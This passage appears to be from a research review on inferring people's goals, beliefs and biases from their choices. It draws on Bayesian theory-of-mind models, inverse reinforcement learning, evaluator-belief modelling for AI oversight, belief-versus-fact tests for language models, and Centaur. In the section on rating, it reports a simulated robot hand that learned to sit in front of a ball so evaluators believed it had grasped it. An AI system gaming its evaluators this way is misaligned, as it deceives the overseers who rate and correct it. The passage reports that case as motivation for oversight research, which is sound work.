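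Their best-known example is a student looking for lunch. He can see a Korean food truck, but a building hides a second parking space. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most onlookers conclude that he wanted a third kind of food, Mexican, and thought a Mexican truck might be there. He never went to a Mexican truck and there wasn't one to see, so onlookers have to infer his desire and his false hope together.

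Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, write out the belief part of this inference for one step. It is a product of two factors:

$$P(b \mid s, a) \propto \Big(\sum_{g} P(g)\, P(a \mid g, b)\Big) \times \Big(\sum_{o,\, b'} P(o \mid s)\, P(b')\, P(b \mid o, b')\Big)$$

Here $g$ is the person's goal, $b'$ their earlier belief, $o$ what they see of the true state $s$, $b$ their updated belief and $a$ their action. The first factor is the probability that someone with that belief takes the action, and the second is the probability that the person reached that belief. The sums run over everything else the onlooker doesn't know. For the loan officer, $o$ is whether she read the headline and $g$ is how cautious she is.

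Baker and colleagues showed people short animations of this kind and asked them to rate what the character wanted and believed. The full model matched the ratings substantially better than two simpler versions, one that inferred desires without considering beliefs and one that ignored what the character saw along the way. This is good evidence about how onlookers think, but weaker evidence that the inferred beliefs are correct, because an animated character has no beliefs to check against.

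### Mistaken ideas about how a system responds

The loan officer was unsure about a fact, but people can also be wrong about what their own actions will do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine give the example of a driver who skids on an icy road, though her steering would have been fine on the road she thought she was on.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person knows how the world responds to each action, and searches for the reward function that best explains their choices. Reddy and colleagues instead gave people tasks with known rewards and searched for the rules of the world under which each person's actions made the most sense. They modelled each person as noisily rational, valuing actions under the rules that person imagined rather than the real ones.

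Watching a person do one task isn't enough to infer how she thinks the controls work. If a pilot always heads for the same landing site, a program can explain everything she does by supposing that she thinks every control leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different targets, and in some experiments also required the inferred rules to stay close to the real ones. In a simulation, they created a user who steered a moving object as if it had no inertia and kept overshooting the target, and their method recovered this mistaken belief.

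They then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with help. The players acted as if gravity were weaker than it was, and the program found that their actions fitted a slower version of the game. To help, the program worked out where the player expected an action to take the craft, then chose the action that would really take it there. With help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

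This early result was promising, but the help also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which may have made the game easier for anyone. The study didn't test a program that slowed the craft without modelling beliefs. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people may know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because the real ones are too hard to use. Explaining gravity to these players wouldn't help them, although the program still could.

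### Why a rating depends on what the evaluator believes

People who rate an AI system's work can be wrong about what it did. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but this looked like a grasp, so they rated it highly. Standard training applies the rating to what the system actually did, so the robot learned to put its hand in front of the ball.

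*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting an evaluator's rating as a response to what she believed had happened. If she gives a high rating because she thinks she saw a robot grasp an object, a system that models this belief can infer that she values grasping.

Their model describes everything the AI does by a list of features that the evaluator cares about. Let $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ be how strongly feature $\omega$ is really present in behaviour $\xi$, and $\varepsilon_\omega(o)$ how strongly the evaluator believes it is present after observing $o$. If $R_\omega$ is how much she values the feature, then the true value of the behaviour and her rating are

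$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega \qquad\qquad G_{\text{rating}}(o) = \sum_\omega \varepsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

The two formulas share the same values $R_\omega$. A system that knows the ratings and the believed features can solve for $R_\omega$, then use the true features to calculate what she would think of the behaviour if she fully understood it. The complete belief model consists of the list of features, their true strengths, their believed strengths, and any known limits on the possible values of $R_\omega$.

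Lang and Forré illustrate this with a child called Alice, who rates four stories. She gives −3 to a story with rule-breaking and a moral lesson, 1 to one with non-linear storytelling and a moral lesson, 0 to one with scariness and a moral lesson, and 4 to one with three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons. The second and fourth ratings together imply that non-linear storytelling is worth 2 to her and a moral lesson −1, so rule-breaking must be worth −2 and scariness 1. The four ratings are enough to predict her rating of any story made from these features.

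### What stays ambiguous

An evaluator's ratings go wrong when she never notices a feature. In Lang and Forré's example, a person rating computer code misses a security vulnerability. If valid code is worth 4 to her and a vulnerability is worth −6, she rates a valid but vulnerable program 4 because she thinks it is safe.

If a system assumes she saw the vulnerability, it concludes that vulnerabilities do no harm, because the program still got the full 4. With the right belief model, it concludes that her ratings contain no information about vulnerabilities and are consistent with any value for them, including a positive one.

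She then rates another vulnerable program, and this time she spots the problem and gives it −2. The system that ignores her beliefs has two programs with the same features and ratings of 4 and −2. If it fits them by least squares, it predicts the average, 1, for both, which makes a vulnerability worth −3. The system that models her beliefs treats only the −2 as a response to a vulnerability, so it gets the correct value.

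| Evaluator's ratings | Inferred value of a vulnerability, ignoring her beliefs | Inferred value, modelling her beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| She misses the only vulnerability | 0 | Undetermined |
| She misses one and spots another | −3 | −6 (correct) |

Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as every change in the true values of behaviours that would leave all the ratings as they are:

$$\text{Ambiguity} = \Big\{ \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\cdot)\, R'_\omega \;:\; R' \text{ is allowed, and } \sum_\omega \varepsilon_\omega(o)\, R'_\omega = 0 \text{ for every } o \Big\}$$

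When the only such change is zero, they call the belief model complete, and the ratings determine the value of every behaviour. They prove that this happens whenever the true features of each behaviour can be obtained by adding and subtracting multiples of the features that the evaluator believed she saw. She can make mistakes, but she must sometimes notice, or think she notices, each flaw that matters.

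Prior knowledge can fill some gaps. If Alice never rates the scary story, but we know that children give scariness and moral lessons equal and opposite values, we can infer from her −1 for moral lessons that her value for scariness is 1.

### Covering an unknown belief model

Nobody knows exactly which features the evaluator cares about or what she believes about each one, although the approach so far assumes this knowledge. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a substitute model is good enough. A substitute covers the true model if, whatever the evaluator's values are, some setting of the substitute gives the same ratings and the same true values as the true model.

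They prove that if a covering model is also complete, any setting that reproduces her ratings gives the correct value of every behaviour, even if the model's features are completely different from hers. However, a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the true one and may be more so, so determining the values may take more ratings or more prior knowledge.

In their example, a robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid and can press a button. An evaluator sees the grid only from below and doesn't care how the scene is oriented. A substitute can list all sixteen arrangements of hand and button separately and still cover her model with no ambiguity, as long as it gives rotated and mirrored arrangements the same value. Without that restriction, it could give one arrangement an extra 1 and its mirror image an extra −1. The two look identical from below, so the difference would cancel out in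 every rating.

For real AI systems, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activations of a large language model as the substitute's features. One copy of the model would read everything the AI did, and a second copy would read only what the evaluator saw. The second copy would also have to miss what she would miss. The system would learn to predict her ratings from the second copy's activations, then apply the same weights to the first copy's activations.

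It is hard to make a capable model miss what a human evaluator would miss. Two suggested approaches are to tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator or to use an earlier, weaker version of it. But a model that plays the evaluator convincingly in its answers may still internally register a vulnerability that the evaluator would miss, and its activations would then misrepresent the evaluator's beliefs. The main results also assume that values simply add up across features and that evaluators can give exact numerical ratings.

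### How far this has been tested on people

Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical and includes no experiments on people or simulated evaluators. The closest human evidence concerns beliefs about what an AI system can do, rather than what it did. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of videos of a self-driving car. One video in each pair showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car copied it imperfectly, and the other showed slower, safer driving.

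Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, others watched it crash into obstacles, and a control group watched nothing. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes preferred the safer driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers participants gave with extremely high confidence, so it isn't clear how strong the effect would be in ordinary rating work.

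Such beliefs can help or hurt, depending on whether they are accurate. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a goal near a cliff and sometimes moved at random. They trained it on the preferences of simulated raters with different beliefs about how often that happened. Accurate beliefs produced the best agent at three of the four levels of randomness. At the fourth, where the agent moved at random 10% of the time, raters who assumed it had perfect control trained a better agent than raters with accurate beliefs. When the agent often moved at random, however, raters who assumed perfect control taught it to walk too close to the edge.

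There is some evidence that beliefs about an AI system change how people rate it, but nobody has yet shown that modelling a real evaluator's mistaken beliefs recovers what she wants.

### Language models that infer beliefs

Building a Bayesian model of belief by hand means choosing the possible goals, the possible beliefs and all the probabilities for each situation. AutoToM uses a language model to do this instead. Given a story and a question about a character, the language model picks out the relevant events, suggests a few possible beliefs and goals, and estimates each probability. AutoToM then applies Bayes' rule.

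It starts with the simplest model that could answer the question. If the answer is still uncertain, it adds another unknown, such as the character's goal, or looks further back in the story. Each model's score is

$$U = -H - \alpha\, n$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how uncertain it is, $n$ is the number of unknown mental variables, and $\alpha$ is a small penalty for each one.

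In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts making a bouquet. The first model leaves out her actions and gives a 50% probability that she believes the roses are fresh. Its entropy of 0.693 and penalty of 0.04 give it a score of −0.733, just below the program's threshold of −0.693, so the program adds her goal and actions. Arranging the roses makes sense only if she thinks they are fresh.

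Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of such questions, using GPT-4o as the language model.

| Method | Average over five tests | Long stories with video (MMToM-QA) | Beliefs about others' beliefs (Hi-ToM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 63.4% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| AutoToM | 80.9% | 75.5% | 72.5% |
| AutoToM with hand-specified models | 82.7% | 79.8% | 74.0% |

The automatic version came within two points of the hand-specified one, which suggests that a language model can automate most of the work of specifying a model. The advantage over GPT-4o alone may not carry over to current systems, because they are far more capable. The questions are also mostly about invented characters in generated stories, where the right answer is known because it is written into the story.

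### Telling a belief from a fact

People often say what they believe, which should make their beliefs easier to model. Suppose the loan officer tells an AI assistant that she believes applicants like this one repay 70% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. If someone asks the assistant what she believes the repayment rate is, the correct answer is 70%. An assistant that answers 80% has given the true rate instead of her belief.

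*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test of whether language models can tell belief from knowledge and fact. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o acknowledged users' first-person beliefs 98.2% of the time when they were true but 64.4% when they were false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. In the 2024 results, models were much more accurate with other people's beliefs (80.7%) than with the user's own (54.4%).

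*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) examined why this happens in ten newer and older open-weight models, including Qwen 3.5. Each question stated a belief and asked whether the user held it, so the right answer was always yes. Half of the 1,000 claims were false. With the verb "believe", models were 28 percentage points less accurate on false claims than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" models were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

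The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation. In a sample of it, 43% of answers checked whether the claim was true, which nobody had asked. On false claims, those answers were right 25% of the time, against 76% for the rest. Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction to the question:

| Instruction about fact-checking | Accuracy on false claims ("believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain") |
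|---|---|
| Required | 37.2% |
| None | 48.3% |
| Forbidden | 80.7% |

The models could evidently do the task but were often answering a different question. Some of the improvement might have come from models answering yes more often, since yes was always correct. A further experiment makes this explanation less likely for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Reducing the attention it paid to the claim while answering raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while the rate at which it recognised false claims fell only from 83% to 80%. The same change did little or nothing for most of the other models.

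Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed frontier models, so these scores may understate what the best current systems can do. Forbidding fact-checking is also only a partial solution. The loan officer's assistant should record that she believes the figure is 70% and also tell her that it is 80%, but Nguyen and Salim warn that an instruction not to fact-check could suppress that correction.

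## Inferring an unknown bias from a person's choices

Most of the methods so far need someone to specify in advance how a person's reasoning goes wrong. Suppose a bank has years of one loan officer's decisions and would like a program to infer both what she wants and what her biases are. No program can do this from the decisions alone, however many there are.

### Any behaviour fits any aim

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a decision-maker into two parts. The reward function $R$ represents what she wants. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains all her rationality and biases. Her behaviour $\pi$ is what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function explain that behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

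They prove that for any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof lets $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function. If any planner is allowed, the officer's record is compatible with wanting the bank to profit, wanting it to fail, or wanting nothing.

More data can't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows her behaviour perfectly. The usual ambiguities in inferring rewards are less serious. An observer can't tell a reward function from one with every reward doubled, but this is harmless because the best action is the same under both. And if a person always acts optimally, watching her in enough different environments can distinguish reward functions that look alike in one of them. When her planner is unknown, watching her in more environments doesn't solve the problem. Using an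 earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a system does on the officer's behalf, there is some reward function consistent with her behaviour under which it falls short by at least half the worst possible amount.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but this rule does not exclude absurd explanations of a person's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By that measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest available, including one in which the planner ignores its reward function.

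| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Does what she does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly irrational and always gets what she least wants |

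Each of these explanations needs a program that reproduces her behaviour, plus a line or two of code. A sensible explanation must also reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter.

Every explanation of a person's choices also has a counterpart with the opposite reward function. If the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two changes cancel and the predicted choices stay the same. In the noisy-choice formula, the probability of approval depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the loan's value. An officer with $\beta = 0.25$ who values a loan at 4 approves it 73% of the time. So does an officer with $\beta = -0.25$ who values it at −4, and who usually does what she wants to avoid. The two minus signs hardly lengthen a program, so a preference for simpler programs can't distinguish the two explanations, and a system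 that chose the wrong one would work against everything the officer wants.

These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the proof to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. An accurate account of a bias needs a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their argument seems plausible, and the problem of the twin doesn't depend on it.

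People infer each other's aims and often agree on what those aims are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how rational they are, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone.

### Assumptions that make the inference possible

One remedy is to watch the person in tasks where her reward is known. Suppose the bank runs an exercise in which it pays the officer according to profit. Each loan earns 20 if repaid and loses 60 if not, and she knows that the chance of repayment is 80%, so the expected profit is 4. She approves 38% of such loans. If $\beta$ is 0.25, she is acting as if each loan were worth −2. Loss aversion would explain this if she weighted losses one and a half times as heavily as gains. A further exercise with different odds would let the bank estimate $\beta$ as well.

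Now she reviews a real file with the same amounts and a 90% chance of repayment. She approves files like it half the time, as if the loan were worth nothing to her. Given her loss aversion, it should be worth 18 − 9 = 9, so something else, perhaps a dislike of the applicant, is lowering its value to her by 9. An observer who overlooked the loss aversion would estimate the dislike at 12.

This calculation assumes that the officer has the same bias in the exercise and at her desk. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. The assumption is also not enough by itself, because she could be trying to lose money and failing in every task. Assuming that she is close to optimal rules out this possibility, but it can mislead when a bias is strong, as with the student who starts nine papers out of ten too late.

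The observer can also ask her what she believes. If she says that 70% of such applicants repay, the observer can put 70% into the formula and check whether dislike is still needed to explain her choices. Montoya and colleagues used beliefs in this way with the Chilean loan officers. But people may not act on the probabilities they state.

Knowing how a person reached a decision may also help to identify their aim. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The call fits both aims, but knowing whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence would show which one she had.

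### Learning the planner with a neural network

Shah and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether a program could learn a person's planner instead of assuming one. They represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and gives the probability of each move. The network is differentiable, meaning one can calculate how a small change in any input or weight would change the output. Training can therefore adjust either the weights or the rewards to match observed behaviour while the other stays fixed. Adjusting the weights teaches the network how the person plans, and adjusting the rewards finds what the person wants.

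Their Algorithm 1 trains the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then infers the rewards in 1,000 others. Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and instead assumes that the behaviour is near-optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then uses it to make an initial guess at the rewards, and finally adjusts the planner and rewards together to fit the biased behaviour.

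The people were simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties and a move could slip sideways. One agent planned optimally, and the other five had biases: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, a short planning horizon, overconfidence and underconfidence. Each of the six also had a version with random noise in its choices. To score a method, the researchers computed the optimal plan for the rewards it had inferred and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

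| Method | Six agents without noise | Six agents with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal agent | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Algorithm 1 (some known rewards) | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Algorithm 2 (near-optimality) | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes an optimal agent | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Averaged over all twelve agents, both learning methods beat the networks that assumed a fixed model. But Shah and colleagues concluded that using a network as the planner reduced performance by more than learning the bias improved it. For the optimal agent without noise, the exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, while a network making the same correct assumption earned 87.3%. The network only approximates the Bellman calculation, and this alone lowered the result by about 11 percentage points. Across the six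 agents without noise, learning the bias did no better than assuming optimality.

That conclusion doesn't hold for the noisy agents. The exact planner treated random moves as deliberate and earned only 48%, far below Algorithm 1. Real people also choose noisily, so these agents are arguably the more relevant half of the test. The comparison would have been fairer with an exact planner that allowed for noise. Better networks than those of 2019 should also reduce the approximation error.

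The experiment also shows how misleading good predictions can be. Shah and colleagues tested how well each method predicted an agent's moves after they had rearranged the walls but kept the rewards the same. These are the results for the optimal agent:

| Method | Share of maximum reward earned | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 2 | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Algorithm 2 without the initial training on an optimal agent | 2.6% | 72.4% |
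| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The method that predicted moves best learned almost nothing about the agent's reward. Without the assumption that the agent was near-optimal, it found one of the many wrong combinations of planner and reward that fit the behaviour. The exact planner's accuracy was low partly because several moves are often equally good.

### Estimating what a driver overlooks

Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between learning everything and assuming one exact bias. Banerjee and colleagues take this approach in their work on attention. They specify the form of the bias and assume that the driver's rewards are known, so they only have to estimate the strength of the bias.

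An observer can't see what a driver attended to, so the method considers every possibility. The probability of a route $\zeta$, given bias strengths $\lambda$, is

$$P(\zeta \mid \lambda) = \sum_{C} \pi_\lambda(C \mid s_1) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $C$ is a set of things the driver might attend to, and $\pi_\lambda(C \mid s_1)$ is the probability that she settles on that set at the start, which depends on how useful each set is and on her habits of attention. The product is the probability that a driver aware of only those things would take each action $a_t$ in turn. The program searches for the $\lambda$ that makes the observed routes most likely.

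Suppose a driver goes straight over a patch of ice. Drivers who notice ice do this 10% of the time, and those who overlook it do so 95% of the time. With no bias, she has an 88% chance of noticing the ice, so the probability that she drives over it is 0.88 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.95, or about 20%. If a bias cuts her chance of noticing to 12%, that probability rises to about 85%. Seeing her drive over the ice once therefore multiplies the odds that she is biased by roughly four.

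Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated agents in a small grid world with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Each agent had a random bias for or against noticing each kind of object, and drove 125 routes, five in each of 25 scenarios. The method recovered the biases about ice and cones well over a range of strengths. It was less accurate about parked cars, even though hitting one lost the agent 100 points and ended the drive, while hitting a cone lost it 10.

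Biases about more consequential objects were harder to recover because the benefit of noticing the object can outweigh the bias. If noticing a parked car improves a driver's plan by 60 points, a driver with a bias of −20 against parked cars still notices it almost every time, as does a driver with a bias of +20, so the two drive identically. If noticing a cone improves the plan by only 5 points, the same two biases produce opposite behaviour. This limits the method's use for safety, because a bias that stays hidden in these scenarios could still matter where the driver has less reason to look.

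Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes full attention, could explain the same behaviour through rewards. They generated 100 routes from an agent that tended to overlook ice and notice cones. They made the task easy by giving the program the true rewards and letting it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the noise and discount rate. The best-fitting agent was noisier than the original and sometimes never reached its goal. It also drove over only one of two ice patches that the original had visited about equally often. They chose this scenario to show that the standard method can fail, so we can't infer from it how often the method fails.

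They then used a realistic driving simulator with ten scenes from recorded traffic, in which vehicles merged, gave way or changed lanes. To keep the calculation manageable, each simulated driver attended to only one other vehicle. Three biases determined which one, based on the other vehicle's position relative to the driver's heading, its direction of travel, and whether it was approaching. Across 215 simulated drivers, the program recovered the biases reliably from 80 routes per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, and more driving did little to improve the estimates.

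This is a best case, because the program fitted the same model that generated the behaviour. The program estimated the biases of simulated drivers only, although the other vehicles followed the paths of real drivers. A real driver may shift her attention during a manoeuvre, have other biases, or care about things the rewards leave out.

### When preferences and beliefs can be separated

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Economists have studied identifiability for decades in models of dynamic discrete choice, where people choose repeatedly among a few options and each choice affects what comes next. Rawat and Rust explain that these models have more unknowns than the choices can determine. Suppose an officer sorts files into ten kinds and approves or rejects each file. Her record gives ten approval rates, but her reward function alone has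 20 entries, one for each decision on each kind of file. Her beliefs and discount rate add more unknowns.

Researchers can infer a person's beliefs from their choices if they know the rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who we can reasonably assume want to win the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers can use where a player aims each serve to infer how likely the player thinks each serve is to win.

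To recover a person's rewards, researchers need to know the person's beliefs and discount rate. They also need an anchor, one action in each situation whose reward they already know. For example, if the reward for rejection is fixed at zero, the officer's ten approval rates determine the ten remaining rewards.

A wrong anchor can make a model mispredict new choices without making it fit the observed ones any worse. Suppose the officer hates turning people down, so that approving a loan is worth −1 to her and rejecting it −5. A model that sets the value of rejection at 0 will put approval at 4 and match her approval rate perfectly. If the bank then lets her refer files to her manager, which is worth 0 to her, the model predicts that she will usually approve, even though she would rather refer.

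Economists often fill in a person's unknown beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the beliefs match the true frequencies. In research on bias, this can rule out the mistaken beliefs being studied. If an officer rejects loans because she thinks 70% will be repaid when the true rate is 80%, her mistake will look like a dislike of the applicants worth 8. Prejudice is hard to separate from mistaken belief in court records for the same reason. Rawat and Rust warn that methods which never estimate beliefs explicitly still assume rational expectations.

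*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) gives a more encouraging result on limited attention, for people who weigh the benefit of information against its cost. In a benchmark case with no hidden differences in taste, researchers who have identified people's preferences and cost of attention can infer their starting beliefs from their choices, even if those beliefs are incorrect. Identifying the preferences first is difficult, because when the beliefs are unknown, researchers can recover only some features of one part of the preferences.

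Even an identifiable bias can be hard to estimate. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) prove that, for any values of the penalty and the constant rate in quasi-hyperbolic discounting, some reward function fits the choices exactly. Researchers can usually narrow the possible values to a finite number if they have data on situations with the same immediate rewards but different future consequences. In simulations, though, such data gave a precise estimate of the product of the penalty and the rate but poor estimates of each.

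A single choice between 100 dollars now and 110 tomorrow can't separate a penalty on all delayed payments from a lower daily rate. A person with a penalty of 0.85 and a daily rate of 0.99 values tomorrow's 110 at 92.6. So does a person with no penalty and a daily rate of 0.8415, and both take the 100. If both payments are moved a month away, the person with the penalty switches to the 110 and the other doesn't. Abbring and colleagues therefore suggest building studies around such reversals, or around people's willingness to restrict their own future options. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows which reward functions remain indistinguishable when people discount in hyperbolic and other non-constant ways.

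Changing the environment can also supply the missing information when a person's planner is already known. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing such a person in two environments with sufficiently different rules determines their rewards up to a constant. The proof doesn't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which applies when the planner is unknown.

### Testing a method before trusting it

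Nobody can look up a real officer's true bias to check an estimate. A bank can, however, find out whether its method would have recovered the bias if it were there:

1. Simulate officers with known biases of various strengths, giving them the same kinds of files, and the same number of files, as the real officers.
2. Run the method on the simulated decisions and compare each estimate with the true value. Do this separately for each bias, since an average could hide a failure like the one with parked cars.
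3. Simulate officers with a different bias from the one in the model, and see whether the method reports a bias that they don't have.
4. Fit the model to the real decisions, then test it on tasks that played no part in the fitting.

The simulations will often show that there are too few decisions to detect the bias. Suppose a bank wants to detect a gambler's fallacy as large as the 8-percentage-point drop in approvals that Chen and colleagues measured. It has 100 decisions from one officer, half of them following an approval, and she approves about half of all files. The difference between her approval rates after an approval and after a rejection has a standard error of 10 points, which is larger than the effect. Reducing it to 4 points would take about 620 decisions. By pooling decisions from all its officers, the bank could measure the gambler's fallacy across its staff long before it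 had enough data to identify which officers had it.

Simulating the wrong bias matters because every model of a person is misspecified, meaning that some of its assumptions are wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred rewards become unreliable. They also point out that the required accuracy depends on the purpose. The wrong reward function can be good enough for a program that only imitates an officer, but not for one that has to find out what she wants.

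For the same reason, the held-out tasks should differ from the original ones in ways that would expose a wrong explanation. A model can infer the wrong aims and still predict choices well on similar tasks, as Shah and colleagues' network did even after the walls had moved. Rawat and Rust describe a better test, in which researchers fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and then correctly predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. A bank could fit its model to an officer's decisions on ordinary files, then predict what she will do when it shuffles their order, tells her the true repayment rate, or pays her by results.

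## Using language models trained on human choices as stand-ins for people

A stand-in model is a language model used to predict or simulate what human participants would do. Trained on a large number of past choices, it could help a bank predict what its loan officers will do next without a theory of why they do it. The model can learn a bias from the choices that bias affects, so nobody has to specify it by hand. However, it may predict some groups better than others, which can create differences between groups that don't exist among real people.

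### Learning how people choose between gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, showed how much a large dataset can add to hand-written theories. They collected online participants' choices between pairs of gambles and analysed 9,831 of these choice problems, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. The released dataset covers about 13,000 problems.

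They trained several neural networks, each with a different amount of theory built in. The most restricted network had to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, as in standard economics, and could learn only how much each sum of money is worth to people. The least restricted network could combine the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles in any way.

| What the network could learn | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
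|---|---|
| The value of each sum of money | 81.4% |
| Those values, and a decision weight for each probability (prospect theory) | 82.3% |
| Any rule, using both gambles at once | 84.8% |
| A blend of two value curves and two weighting curves | 84.2% |

The least constrained network is only a few points more accurate, but its advantage shows that how much people value a gamble depends on the alternative. The blended model is nearly as accurate and much easier to understand. It has two value curves, one that is loss-averse and one that treats gains and losses alike, and two weighting curves, one that inflates small probabilities and one that leaves probabilities unchanged. A network sets the mix of curves based on both gambles. If loan officers' choices vary in a similar way, a single estimate of an officer's loss aversion will be too high for some files and too low for others.

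The hand-written theories did better than the flexible networks when Peterson and colleagues trained on amounts of data typical of earlier research. A bank with only a few hundred decisions to train on should therefore probably still use a hand-written formula instead of a network.

### How Centaur learns from experiments

These networks can predict only choices between gambles. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a single model meant to predict choices in any experiment that researchers can describe in words.

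The Psych-101 dataset contains over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, taken from 160 psychology experiments transcribed into text by hand. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session. A transcript of a lending experiment, for example, would start with the instructions, then give the details of the first file, the key the officer pressed and whether the loan was repaid, then move to the second file, and so on.

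They then took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on the transcripts. They left the original parameters alone and trained small added components called adapters, which amounted to 0.15% of the model's size. Training minimised this loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln P(c_t \mid I, x_1, c_1, f_1, \dots, x_t)$$

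Here $I$ is the instructions, $x_t$ is what the participant saw on trial $t$, $c_t$ is the choice and $f_t$ is the feedback. If the officer rejects a file, that choice adds 0.51 to the sum if the model gave rejection a 60% chance, and 0.11 if it gave rejection a 90% chance. The loss covers only the participant's responses, so predicting the wording of the instructions or the files does not reduce it.

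Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average loss was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised models from cognitive science. These losses mean that the models typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of 64%, 56% and 57% respectively. Centaur also predicted people's responses better than Llama did on a familiar task with a new cover story, a gambling task with an extra option, and a test of logical reasoning, which Psych-101 doesn't cover.

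The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialised models. As Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, researchers usually fit such models to each individual, whereas here one set of parameters was used for everyone.

### Small models can match Centaur on familiar experiments

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. Models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters matched a 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments.

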